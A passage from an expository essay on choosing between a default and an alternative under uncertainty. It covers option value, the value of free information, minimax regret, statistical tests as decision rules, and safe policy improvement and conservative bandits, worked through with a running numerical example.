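If she adopts the alternative and cannot go back, she expects 50 in each period. If she waits, she gets 40 in the first period and then knows the state. In the good state she adopts the alternative and gets 100, and in the bad state she keeps the default and gets 40, for an average of 70. Waiting therefore gives her 10 less in the first period and 20 more in the second. If she can adopt now and go back later, she expects 50 in the first period and 70 in the second, so she has no reason to wait.

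*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this argument into environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) presents a version in which someone must decide whether to develop land before knowing what it will be worth in its natural state. Fisher stresses that the argument does not rely on risk aversion. Waiting is valuable because it lets the person deciding act on what she learns. The argument therefore needs all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and learning, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The decision maker in the example would adopt at once if she had no prospect of learning the state.

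Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and confusing them can lead to a wrong decision. The quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has waited, which here is 70 minus 50, or 20. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much she gains from being able to wait. It is 10 here, because she would adopt and get 100 if the choice were now or never, and she gets 110 if she can wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on work by Mensink and Requate to show how the two measures differ, though Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. On Traeger's rule, she adds the quasi-option value of 20 to the 10 she could gain by adopting in the second period without having learned anything. The total of 30 is more than the 20 by which adopting now beats never adopting, so waiting is better. An analyst who counted only the quasi-option value might call the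 decision a tie.

Irreversibility raises the standard for leaving the default, but a high enough chance of success can still justify it. If that chance is p, adopting irreversibly yields 200p and waiting yields 80 + 60p, so she should adopt at once if p is above about 0.57, compared with 0.4 in a single period. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an investor should commit only when the cost of deferring is greater than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

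The example assumes that she learns the state whatever she does, but often she can learn about an alternative only by trying it. If she can try it for one period and then go back, she expects 100p in the first period and 100p + 40(1 − p) in the second, a total of 40 + 160p. Keeping the default for both periods yields 80, so a trial is better whenever p is above 0.25. If p is between 0.25 and 0.4, the alternative is worth less than the default in the first period, but the value of the information is enough to justify leaving the default. Every value from 0.3 to 0.7 is above 0.25, so a reversible trial would satisfy even the inertia rule.

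Waiting can also have drawbacks that the table omits. If the offer lapses after the first period, keeping the default is the irreversible choice, and the decision maker should adopt now for 100 rather than settle for 80. Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, study a less obvious drawback. If an organisation can carry out only so many projects at a time, a postponed project may have to compete with newer ones. The organisation may then never carry it out, or may do so only by delaying something better. Planners therefore have a reason to decide earlier than the standard theory would recommend.

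Medicine regulators face the same choice between adopting and waiting. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, imagine a new drug with an estimated 65% chance of curing a disease, against 55% for the standard treatment. Each year 500 patients need treatment. If the regulator held the drug back for two years to run another trial, those patients would lose about 127 years of good health, but better-informed treatment over the following decade would save about 435. The regulator should therefore wait, even though the new drug has the higher expected benefit. The figures come from ten simulated cases and only illustrate the method.

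A regulator may also be able to approve a drug while research continues. The tutorial *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends considering how hard the approval would be to undo. Clinical guidelines take time and effort to change, and approval may make it harder to collect the remaining data. Approval with research resembles the reversible adoption worth 120 if these obstacles are small, but holding the drug back may be better if they are large. Patients lose any benefit from the drug while it is held back.

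### Free information

The gain from waiting in the example comes from a general result about information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

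The proof compares two sums. Let e run over the possible results of an observation, and let EU(f | e) be the expected utility of option f once she has seen e:

choosing now: max over f of Σ P(e) · EU(f | e)

choosing after looking: Σ P(e) · [max over f of EU(f | e)]

If she looks, she can take the best option for each e, whereas choosing now commits her to the same option whatever e would have been. She could still take the same option every time after looking, so the sum for looking is at least as large. It is larger if some result she thinks possible would make her current choice worse than another option.

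In the one-period example with p = 0.5, a free test that identifies the state correctly 80% of the time raises her expected payoff from 50 to 60. She adopts the alternative after a favourable result, when it is worth 80, and keeps the default, worth 40, after an unfavourable result, when the alternative is worth only 20. A test that is right only 55% of the time is useless to her, because the alternative is worth 45 even after an unfavourable result and she would adopt it anyway. The weaker test does no harm as long as she knows how unreliable it is.

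In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof assumes looking does not alter the situation. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, just before it is needed, lights it to make sure it works. The proof also assumes that the person deciding is certain she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to panic on seeing it, may have good reason not to look.

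The states also must not depend on what she chooses. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists this among the conditions, along with some technical restrictions on the prior. It also notes that in games, where other people react to what a player knows, more information can leave the player worse off. For example, a seller who sees a buyer inspecting the goods may raise the price.

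Some philosophers judge an act partly by what it is evidence for, and so reject the condition on states. Skyrms illustrates the result with Newcomb's problem, in which an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor expected the player to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. If the player can look inside first, she will want the extra thousand whatever she sees, and taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque one is empty. A player who treats her acts as evidence would therefore refuse a free look. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. The running example is unaffected because its state is independent of the choice.

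Good's theorem also assumes that a decision maker's values are settled. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for reflecting on what one wants. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A decision maker who is unsure how much she would value an outcome may have a reason to postpone an irreversible choice even when she has nothing left to learn about the state of the world.

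### Where the prior comes from

All these calculations need a prior, and an unfamiliar alternative may offer little to base one on. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy on this ground, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. The choice of prior can change the decision. In the shrinkage example, a prior mean of 20 led to a threshold of 60, but a prior mean of 10 raises it to 70. Given an estimate of 65, someone with the first prior would leave the default and someone with the second would keep it, and neither could show that the other was wrong. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when the same data are used to select the winner and measure its effect.

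Ben-Haim prefers a method without probabilities. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still reach it. But the choice then depends heavily on the minimum, much as it did on the prior. If she requires 40, a default known to be worth 40 passes however wrong the estimates are, so no alternative can do better. If she requires 45, the default fails, and any alternative with an estimate above 45 beats it.

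Bayesians usually reply that she has to choose, and keeping the default is also a choice. If she has no other reason for keeping it, she is acting as if the average chance of the good state were below 0.4. A Bayesian would rather she considered that number openly, and she only needs to know whether it is above or below 0.4. Vickers and colleagues describe how medical analysts look for such tipping points. One study looked at steroids for pregnant women who had a respiratory infection and were at risk of giving birth early. The estimated risk of intensive care with steroids was 22%, and withholding them would have become the better strategy only if that risk had been at least 32%. Doctors who disagreed about the exact risk could therefore still agree on the treatment.

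More evidence also makes the choice of prior matter less. If the decision maker could average ten independent estimates instead of using one, the error variance would fall from 100 to 10, and the thresholds of 60 and 70 would fall to 42 and 43. Records of similar alternatives can help set the prior, as in the hierarchical model.

Giving up the single prior also has a drawback. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories proposed for them, although this depends partly on how they plan a sequence of choices. For example, Elga's maxmin chooser sometimes pays to avoid information.

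The reply is weakest for a choice that arises only once, with an alternative unlike anything on record. There may be no data to make different priors converge and no similar cases to learn from. In the running example, averages of 0.35 and 0.5 are both plausible but fall on opposite sides of the tipping point. A Bayesian whose average is 0.5 should take the alternative, but she has no argument that would persuade someone whose average is 0.35.

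## Minimising the largest regret

In 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility, Savage described a rule that does not require a prior. The decision maker works out how far each option could fall short of whichever option turns out best, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

### Savage's criterion

This shortfall is the option's regret. For an option f in state s, it is

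R(f, s) = [max over g of u(g(s))] − u(f(s))

where g runs over all the available options. The word does not refer to a feeling. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of a policymaker who must compensate people for wrong decisions, so that the largest regret is the most she might have to pay.

In the running example, the default has a regret of 60 in the good state, where the alternative would have yielded 100, and none in the bad state. The alternative has a regret of 40 in the bad state and none in the good one. She takes the alternative because its largest regret is smaller.

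This calculation does not use her knowledge that p is between 0.3 and 0.7. To use it, she can treat each value of p as a state and compare expected utilities. She only needs to check the two ends of the range, because each option's largest regret always occurs at one of them.

| Option | Value at p = 0.3 | Regret | Value at p = 0.7 | Regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
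| Alternative | 30 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 10 |

Her largest possible regret is a missed gain of 30 if she keeps the default and a loss of 10 if she leaves it, so she leaves it, although under the inertia rule she would stay. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) calculate regret over a set of priors in this way in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*. They prove that someone who minimises this regret never picks an option that another beats under every prior. So whenever the inertia rule allows her to leave the default, minimising regret requires her to leave it, though perhaps for a different option.

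A maxmin chooser compares only the low ends, 30 and 40, and would keep the default even if the alternative might be worth 700. Savage called this criterion "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, adds that someone who uses it to choose between two treatments will ignore the results of a clinical trial. Favourable results make the worst state less likely but do not rule it out.

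With a single alternative worth between L and U, and a default worth d in between, she leaves the default if U − d is greater than d − L, or equivalently if the midpoint of L and U is above d. In the example the midpoint is 50, so she acts like a Bayesian who gives the good state a probability of 0.5. She doesn't have to choose a prior, but her choice now depends on the ends of the range. If she also considered p = 0.05 plausible, the alternative could be worth as little as 5, the largest regret from choosing it would be 35, and she would keep the default.

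This dependence can favour an option with a poor record. Manski applies the rule to two ways of sentencing offenders in Utah. Judges had given treatment B to 89% of offenders, with a success rate of 41%, and treatment A to the other 11%, with a success rate of 23%. Manski assumes nothing about how the judges chose, or about how offenders would have fared under the treatment they did not get. If everyone had received A, the success rate could therefore have been anything from 2.5% to 91.5%. The range for B is only 36.5% to 47.5%. The largest regret is 45 percentage points for A and 55 for B, so a planner who minimises it picks A. If she believed the judges had assigned treatments at random, she would pick B.

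### Splitting the choice

Some decision makers can divide their choice. A health service can give a new drug to some patients and the established one to the rest. Suppose a share a goes to the alternative and the remainder to the default, and that total utility is the average over the two groups. If the alternative turns out to be worth U, the regret is (1 − a)(U − d), because too few people got it. If it turns out to be worth L, the regret is a(d − L), because too many did. Raising a lowers the first of these and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

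a = (U − d) / (U − L)

At this share, the largest regret is (U − d)(d − L) / (U − L). In the running example, L is 30, U is 70 and d is 40, so the share is 30/40, or 0.75, and the largest regret is 7.5. That is less than the 10 she risks by choosing the alternative outright. If she knew only that the alternative was worth between 0 and 100, the share would be 0.6 and the largest regret 24.

A Bayesian with an average of 0.5 would reject this split and move everyone to the alternative, because each person moved adds expected utility. Someone who follows the inertia rule would also reject it, because at p = 0.3 it is worth only 32.5.

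The economist Charles Manski has argued since 2000 that planners should judge their choices by regret when they cannot defend a prior. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for diversification by comparing two possible errors. A planner who gives everyone the default cannot adopt something worse, but she may miss something better. If she gives everyone the alternative, she faces the opposite risk. If she splits people between the two, she will certainly make one error or the other for some of them, but she limits the possible loss from either and learns how the alternative performs.

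The rule protects the planner's total, but each patient still gets one drug or the other. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, acknowledge that this may be controversial because people with the same needs receive unequal treatment. Opocher notes that planners hardly ever use such rules in practice.

If the choice cannot be divided, she can take the alternative with probability 0.75 instead. Her largest regret, averaged over the possible results of the draw, is again 7.5. But if the draw selects the default, keeping it risks a regret of 30, while ignoring the draw and taking the alternative risks only 10. The argument for randomising therefore works only if she is prepared to abide by the result.

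Without randomisation, she picks whichever option would have had the larger share. Manski simulated a rule of this type for two treatments that either succeed or fail, using records that show only how people fared under the treatment they received. Oddly, the largest regret rose from about 0.34 to 0.40 as the sample grew from 25 people to 100. With few observations, chance variation in the data partly randomises the choice, and a larger sample reduces that variation.

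### How an option nobody wants can change the choice

Suppose a third option becomes available that pays 0 in the good state and 90 in the bad one. Its expected utility is 63 at p = 0.3 and 27 at p = 0.7.

| Option | Value at p = 0.3 | Regret | Value at p = 0.7 | Regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Alternative | 30 | 33 | 70 | 0 | 33 |
| Newcomer | 63 | 0 | 27 | 43 | 43 |

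The default now has the smallest largest regret of the three options. She would have chosen the alternative if it and the default were her only options. Adding the newcomer makes her keep the default, even though she does not choose the newcomer and her beliefs about the other two have not changed. The newcomer raises the standard at p = 0.3 from 40 to 63. This increases the alternative's largest regret more than the default's, because the alternative's largest regret was already at p = 0.3.

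Herman Chernoff objected to this menu dependence in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option, so whoever draws up the list of options has considerable power over the result. The same paper shows that other ways of combining regrets have this defect too, unless they amount to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities for the scenarios. Removing an option can also change preferences among the rest. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three actions, but once one is unavailable she strictly prefers one of the other two.

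Manski replies that consistency across menus has no value in itself, and that menu dependence matters only if it makes the decision maker worse off. If only one option minimises the largest regret, no other available option is at least as good in every state and better in some. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that one cannot judge such consistency conditions without considering the context of the choice. These replies show that menu dependence need not lead to a plainly bad choice, but not why the newcomer should affect how she chooses between the other two.

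She also returns to the default only if she cannot split or randomise, because otherwise she could use the newcomer as a hedge. A fair coin toss between the alternative and the newcomer is worth 45 + 5p, which is above 40 for every p. The split that minimises her largest regret gives about 57% to the alternative, 43% to the newcomer and nothing to the default, with a largest regret of about 18.7.

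### What the axioms require

John Milnor gave axioms for minimax regret and several rival rules in 1954. Jörg Stoye later did so in the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, which Bewley also used. Gulko and Leung's *Maximin Safety* (2018) restates Stoye's axioms for the version without probabilities. Under these axioms, preferences on any given menu are complete and transitive, and mixing every option on the menu with the same further option does not change their ranking. The decision maker never objects to hedging between two options she likes equally. A symmetry axiom rules out treating any state as more likely than another.

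Stoye's remaining axiom limits menu dependence. Adding an option that is not strictly best in any state must not change the ranking of the others. In the running example, a second, inferior default worth a sure 35 would therefore have no effect, but the newcomer does because it is strictly best at p = 0.3.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares these axioms with those for other rules, including a version of minimax regret for sets of priors. Bewley's theory drops completeness and the maxmin rule weakens the mixing axiom, but in both, the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, whereas under minimax regret it may. Anyone who rejects a single prior must therefore choose which of these properties to give up.

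### Distance from the worst option

Gulko and Leung propose a rule that reverses the comparison. An option's safety in a state is its utility minus that of the worst available option in that state, and under "maximin safety" she picks the option whose smallest safety is largest. Their illustration is a group of hunters running from a bear, each of whom needs only to be faster than the slowest. Another of their examples has four options, and each of four rules picks a different one:

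| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | Maximax (highest best outcome) |
| B | 3 | 6 | Maximin safety |
| C | 2 | 7 | Minimax regret |
| D | 4 | 4 | Maximin (highest worst outcome) |

In the running example, the default and the alternative tie under maximin safety, because each is the worse option at one end of the range. Adding an inferior copy of either breaks the tie. Adding a sure 35 raises the default's smallest safety to 5 and leaves the alternative's at 0. Adding instead a poorer version of the alternative, which pays 80 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, raises the alternative's smallest safety to 6 and leaves the default's at 0. Neither addition would affect someone minimising regret.

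People respond to inferior copies. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, researchers offered 106 people a choice between $6 and a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added an unattractive pen for another 115 people, 46% took the good pen and 2% took the unattractive one. Gulko and Leung regard maximin safety as about as reasonable as minimax regret, because the axioms differ only in which irrelevant options must not affect the choice. This is plausible in a contest where the person in last place is eliminated. But for someone who cares only about her own outcome, an option's advantage over one she would never have taken seems a poor reason to choose it.

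### When more data cannot settle the question

Recent work on minimax regret concentrates on partial identification, where even unlimited data would narrow the alternative's value only to a range. For example, a trial in one city may not show how a policy would work in another. Qiu and Stoye consider someone who knows the status quo's value and has an estimate x of the alternative's improvement over it. The estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Even without this error, it could miss the true improvement by up to k in either direction.

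If k is at most about 1.25σ, she minimises her largest regret by adopting the alternative whenever x is positive. If k is larger, many rules are optimal, and every optimal rule in a broad class requires her to randomise when x is close to zero. Under one such rule, the probability of adoption rises linearly from 0 at x = −k\* to 1 at x = k\*, where k\* is somewhat smaller than k. If x, σ and k are all 10, she adopts the alternative outright. If k is 20 instead, k\* is about 18.8 and she adopts with a probability of about 0.77 under this rule. This is close to the 0.75 in the running example, where the alternative's improvement over the default lies within 20 of 10.

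Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a subsidy for students in Colombia, asking whether the government should raise the ability score needed to qualify. The data suggest that raising it would cost society about $6,300 per affected student, but they show the subsidy's effect only for students at the existing cut-offs. The value of k depends on how quickly the effect could change away from those cut-offs. Qiu and Stoye tried three increases in the required score and three assumptions about how quickly the effect could change. In five of the nine cases, the rule is to leave the requirement alone, and in the other four it is to raise it with a probability between 6% and 24%. They admit that the application involves "leaps of faith", including the assumption that the estimate's error is exactly normal.

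*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) offers a way to justify the rule when the data are not exactly normal. Theorists usually let the sample grow without limit, so σ shrinks to zero while k stays the same. Too many rules then count as optimal for the theory to give much guidance. Montiel Olea and colleagues instead let k shrink along with σ, which preserves the trade-off between them. They recommend putting the estimate directly into the formula for the share when a planner has so much data that only k matters. With the default's value set at zero, the share is (x + k) / 2k, the same formula as before in different notation.

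Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, object that someone who adopts such a rule in advance may not want to follow it once she sees the data. They develop an example of Stoye's with two treatments of unknown value, assigned by coin toss. Of 1,000 people given the old treatment, 550 recover, and of 100 given the new one, 99 recover. Under the minimax regret rule for this design, each success counts as a vote for the treatment the person received, and each failure as a vote for the other. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 550 + 1 = 551, so the planner keeps the old treatment even though 55% of people recovered on it and 99% recovered on the new one.

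The rule guards against the cases where regret could be largest, which in this design are those where the success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. The data show a difference of 44 points, so the planner would be guarding against cases she no longer has reason to fear. Fair coin tosses would almost never put 1,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, and with groups of equal size the rule favours the treatment with the higher success rate. But in simulations with 1,000 people, Lim and Park found a meaningful share of cases in which the planner would keep a treatment that an ordinary statistical test would reject, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1. Under one of their proposed remedies, she first uses the data to narrow down the plausible states and then minimises her largest regret over those.

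The rule can also fail to use any of the data. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. If she knows this quantile for the default and has data only on the alternative, she keeps the default when the known quantile is above 0.5 and can always choose the alternative when it is below 0.5, whatever the data show. At exactly 0.5, every rule has the same largest regret.

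These calculations give a loss from wrongly leaving the default the same weight as an equal gain missed by wrongly keeping it. Aleksey Tetenov relaxed this in 2012 by multiplying the regret from wrongly leaving by a weight K. In the running example without splitting, the regret is 10K from wrongly leaving and 30 from wrongly keeping, so she keeps the default if K is above 3. Opocher reports Tetenov's finding that, with normally distributed estimates, a planner who requires significance at the 5% level before leaving the default acts as if K were about 102.

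## Requiring statistical evidence of improvement over the default

It is common to use a hypothesis test as a rule for keeping the default, adopting a new option only if it passes at the 5% level. This practice corresponds to a weight of 102, which sounds extreme.

### Hypothesis tests as decision rules

Suppose the decision maker in the running example has a record of the state on 20 earlier, independent occasions, and the state had the same chance p of being good on each. The alternative is better if p is above 0.4. To reject the hypothesis that p is 0.4 or less at the 5% level, she needs at least 13 good states, because 12 or more would occur about 5.7% of the time if p were exactly 0.4. A less demanding rule is to adopt the alternative if the state was good more than 40% of the time, which means at least 9 times in 20. The table shows her average loss under each rule, which is the chance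 of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from a wrong choice.

| True chance of the good state | Better option | Average loss if she requires 13 | Average loss if she requires 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Default | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | Alternative | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | Alternative | 11.7 | 1.1 |

With the test, she almost never adopts an inferior alternative. But if the alternative is worth 50, she keeps the default 87% of the time.

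Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, named these two kinds of loss separately. Type I regret comes from adopting an inferior innovation, and Type II regret from rejecting a superior one. If the estimated improvement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, a test at the 5% level means adopting the alternative when the estimate is above 1.645σ. The largest Type I regret is then about 0.008σ, when the alternative is worse by about 0.4σ. The largest Type II regret is about 0.84σ, when the alternative is better by about 1.45σ. Multiplying Type I regret by a weight of about 102 makes the two maximums equal. For a test at the 1% level, Opocher puts the weight at about 970.

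The usual error rates can also fail to reflect how much harm each error does. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which patients live for one year on average under the existing treatment and either four months or five years under a new one. A conventional test might have a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the new treatment is better, wrongly rejecting it loses four years of life, so the expected loss is 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates would reduce the largest expected loss to 0.2 years.

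A regulator may still have good reason to be strict. If it approved every product with a favourable estimate, about half of the useless ones would pass by luck, and companies would have an incentive to submit more of them. This argument depends on who proposes the alternatives, so it doesn't justify using the same test to choose among options that nobody is promoting.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, let a decision maker with inconclusive data pay for another study before choosing between the default and the alternative. To minimise her largest regret, including the cost of the study, she adopts the alternative if the estimate is far enough above zero, keeps the default if it is equally far below, and pays for the study if it is in between.

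The conventional cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is then right only if the new study costs a particular amount. That amount is 0.15% of the first study's standard error if the new study would be as precise as the first, and 7% if it would reveal the true effect exactly. With a standard error of 10, these costs are 0.015 and 0.7 units of utility. If the study costs more, she should decide on weaker evidence. The calculation leaves out any benefits lost during the delay, which would be a further reason to decide sooner. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the calculation to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming each programme would cost $10 million to roll out. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one.

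### The largest guaranteed improvement

A test gives a single verdict on the alternative as a whole. But a hospital or a company usually has a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in each situation, and the data may support changing it in some situations and not in others. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, propose choosing the policy π that maximises

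min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

Here π_B is the default policy, Ξ is the set of models consistent with the data, and ρ(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π if model ξ is correct. The decision maker scores each policy by its improvement over the default under whichever model in Ξ makes that improvement smallest, then picks the policy with the highest score. The default always scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero and cannot be worse than the default if the true model is in Ξ.

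In the running example, the models are the values of p from 0.3 to 0.7. The alternative's improvement over the default ranges from −10 to 30, and she keeps the default because the worst improvement is negative. Splitting the choice between the two does not help, because the worst improvement is still negative for any share that goes to the alternative. With one alternative, she leaves the default exactly when the inertia rule would allow it. If several options beat the default under every model, she also has a way to choose among them, which Bewley's theory did not provide.

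The rule is to compare both policies under the same model. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with the standard approach, in which a new policy must do better in its worst case than the default does in its best case. Suppose again that the default is worth 20 + 30p instead of a flat 40. The alternative is worth at least 30 and the default at most 41, so someone using the standard approach would keep the default. But the alternative is better by at least 1 for every p in the range, so someone comparing the two under the same model would adopt it. Even an exact copy of the default would fail the standard test, because the copy's worst case is 29 and the default's best case is 41.

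The same reasoning explains why the method falls back to the default state by state. In one of the paper's examples, a decision maker passes through two states. She understands the first well and could gain 1 there by departing from the default. The second will bring either 10 or −10, and the default action is already the best one there. If she changes only her action in the first state, her total is 11 or −9, instead of the default's 10 or −10. The standard approach rejects this change because its worst outcome, −9, is below the default's best, 10, even though the change gains 1 whichever model is right. Where the data don't rule out that a change would do harm, making it usually lowers the guaranteed improvement, so the chosen policy tends to keep the default action there.

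Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no fast method works for every case. Even finding the worst model for a single given policy is NP-hard. The worst model has to make the new policy do badly and the default do well at the same time, and an assumption about a state that both policies visit affects both totals. The worst assumption therefore can't be picked separately for each state, as it could if only one policy mattered. Petrik and colleagues proved the result by showing how to encode the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula as a problem of this type.

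The difficulty disappears if the decision maker knows exactly how the default behaves. The default's reward is then the same under every model, so she only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case reward, as a maxmin chooser would, and algorithms can do this quickly. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that treats the model of the default as exact. The approximation is reasonable if the default has been in use and generated most of the data.

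They tested the approximation in two simulations, one of customers using a website and the other of a battery owner buying and selling electricity. In the website problem, trusting the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the default when there were few observations. The approximation reliably improved on the default, and it did much better than the other methods when data were scarce, even though a random policy had generated the data. In the battery problem, it gave the best results in most cases, though these were averages of only five runs.

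### Comparing with the default or with the best option

In the running example, the alternative's improvement over the default ranges from −10 to 30. Someone who minimises her largest regret would take the alternative, while someone who maximises her guaranteed improvement would keep the default.

| Option | Worst improvement over the default | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 30 |
| Alternative | −10 | 10 |

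The default's improvement over itself is always zero, so the first comparison leaves out the gain of 30 that she might miss. In the second comparison, the missed gain counts against the default just as a loss counts against the alternative. A decision maker who must answer for any deterioration, but not for missed opportunities, may prefer the first. If she cares equally about both, she has no obvious reason to compare everything with the default. In a related comparison, *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) finds that minimax regret requires weaker evidence than a test at the 1% or 5% level, because it accounts for the size of a possible loss as well as the chance of an error.

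The contrast is sharpest when more data could not narrow the range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies records of programmes that people chose to join. People who sign up for job training may be more motivated than those who do not, and might have earned more anyway. The planner has to assume a limit, Λ, on how far such hidden factors can change the odds of joining. If Λ is 2, someone who seems to have an even chance of joining may really have a chance between one third and two thirds. The effect of training on each group of people could then lie anywhere in some range.

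Jin and colleagues prove that, to guarantee the largest improvement over training nobody, a planner should train a group only if its entire range of possible effects is above zero. Under an earlier rule by Pu and Zhang, the planner also trains a group if its range includes zero but extends further above zero than below. For a range of −10 to 30, Pu and Zhang's rule recommends training, but Jin and colleagues' rule does not. In data from an American job-training study, a method that ignored hidden factors recommended training for almost everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed hidden factors more influence, their recommendations became more selective, favouring people with more education but lower previous earnings.

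### Safe policy improvement with limited data

Machine learning researchers call the general problem safe policy improvement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the task as using past data to find a policy that, with high probability, performs worse than the default by at most a small permitted amount. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a formal guarantee requires a substantial amount of data on every action in every state.

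A practical alternative, which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, is to count how often each action appears in the data for each state. An action that appears too rarely keeps the probability it had under the default policy. The rest of the probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value. Suppose doctors treating a certain type of patient choose treatment A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If C appears too rarely in the data and B looks better than A, the new policy gives B to 80% of these patients and C to 20%. C keeps its share even if it looks like the best or worst of the three.

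*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies this method to children on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The default is what clinicians already do, which the policy follows in any state where no action has enough data.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines this kind of fallback with a statistical test. An algorithm first proposes a policy that may abstain in some cases, where the default applies instead. The decision maker adopts the combined policy only if a lower confidence limit on its improvement over the default is high enough. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the default at most 5% of the time.

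### Exploring without falling far below the default

These rules can keep an option out forever if the only way to learn about it is to try it. In the running example, the decision maker had 20 observations of the state without having to take the alternative. Suppose instead that she sees the state only when she takes the alternative. She starts with no record, so she cannot reject the hypothesis that the alternative is worse, and she keeps the default. She therefore never builds a record, and would never find out if the alternative were worth 70 each time. The counting method has the same problem, since an action that the default policy never uses will never appear in its data.

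To learn anything, she has to accept some risk of doing worse than the default for a while. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit that risk by setting a floor under her total reward. A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a series of choices among the same options in which the chooser sees only the reward of the option she picks. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% below the revenue that its present design would have brought in. If the default has an expected reward of μ₀ per round and the company can give up a share α, the constraint is

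total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t

The amount by which the total exceeds this floor is a budget for exploration. Each round with the default adds αμ₀ to it, and each round with an option worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

In the running example, let the state vary independently from round to round with the same unknown p, and let α be 0.1. The floor rises by 36 each round, so choosing the default adds 4 to the budget. The decision maker knows only that the alternative is worth at least 30, so she must assume that choosing it could reduce the budget by as much as 6.

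| Round | Choice | Guaranteed expected total | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 2 | Default | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 3 | Alternative | 110 | 108 | 2 |
| 4 | Default | 150 | 144 | 6 |
| 5 | Alternative | 180 | 180 | 0 |

At this rate she can try the alternative in two rounds out of five. She can update her estimate of p as results come in. Once she is confident that the alternative is worth at least 36, trying it no longer reduces the budget, so she can try it as often as she likes until she knows whether it is worth more than 40. If she had known nothing about p at the start, she would have had to allow for a reward of 0 and use the default for nine rounds before her first trial.

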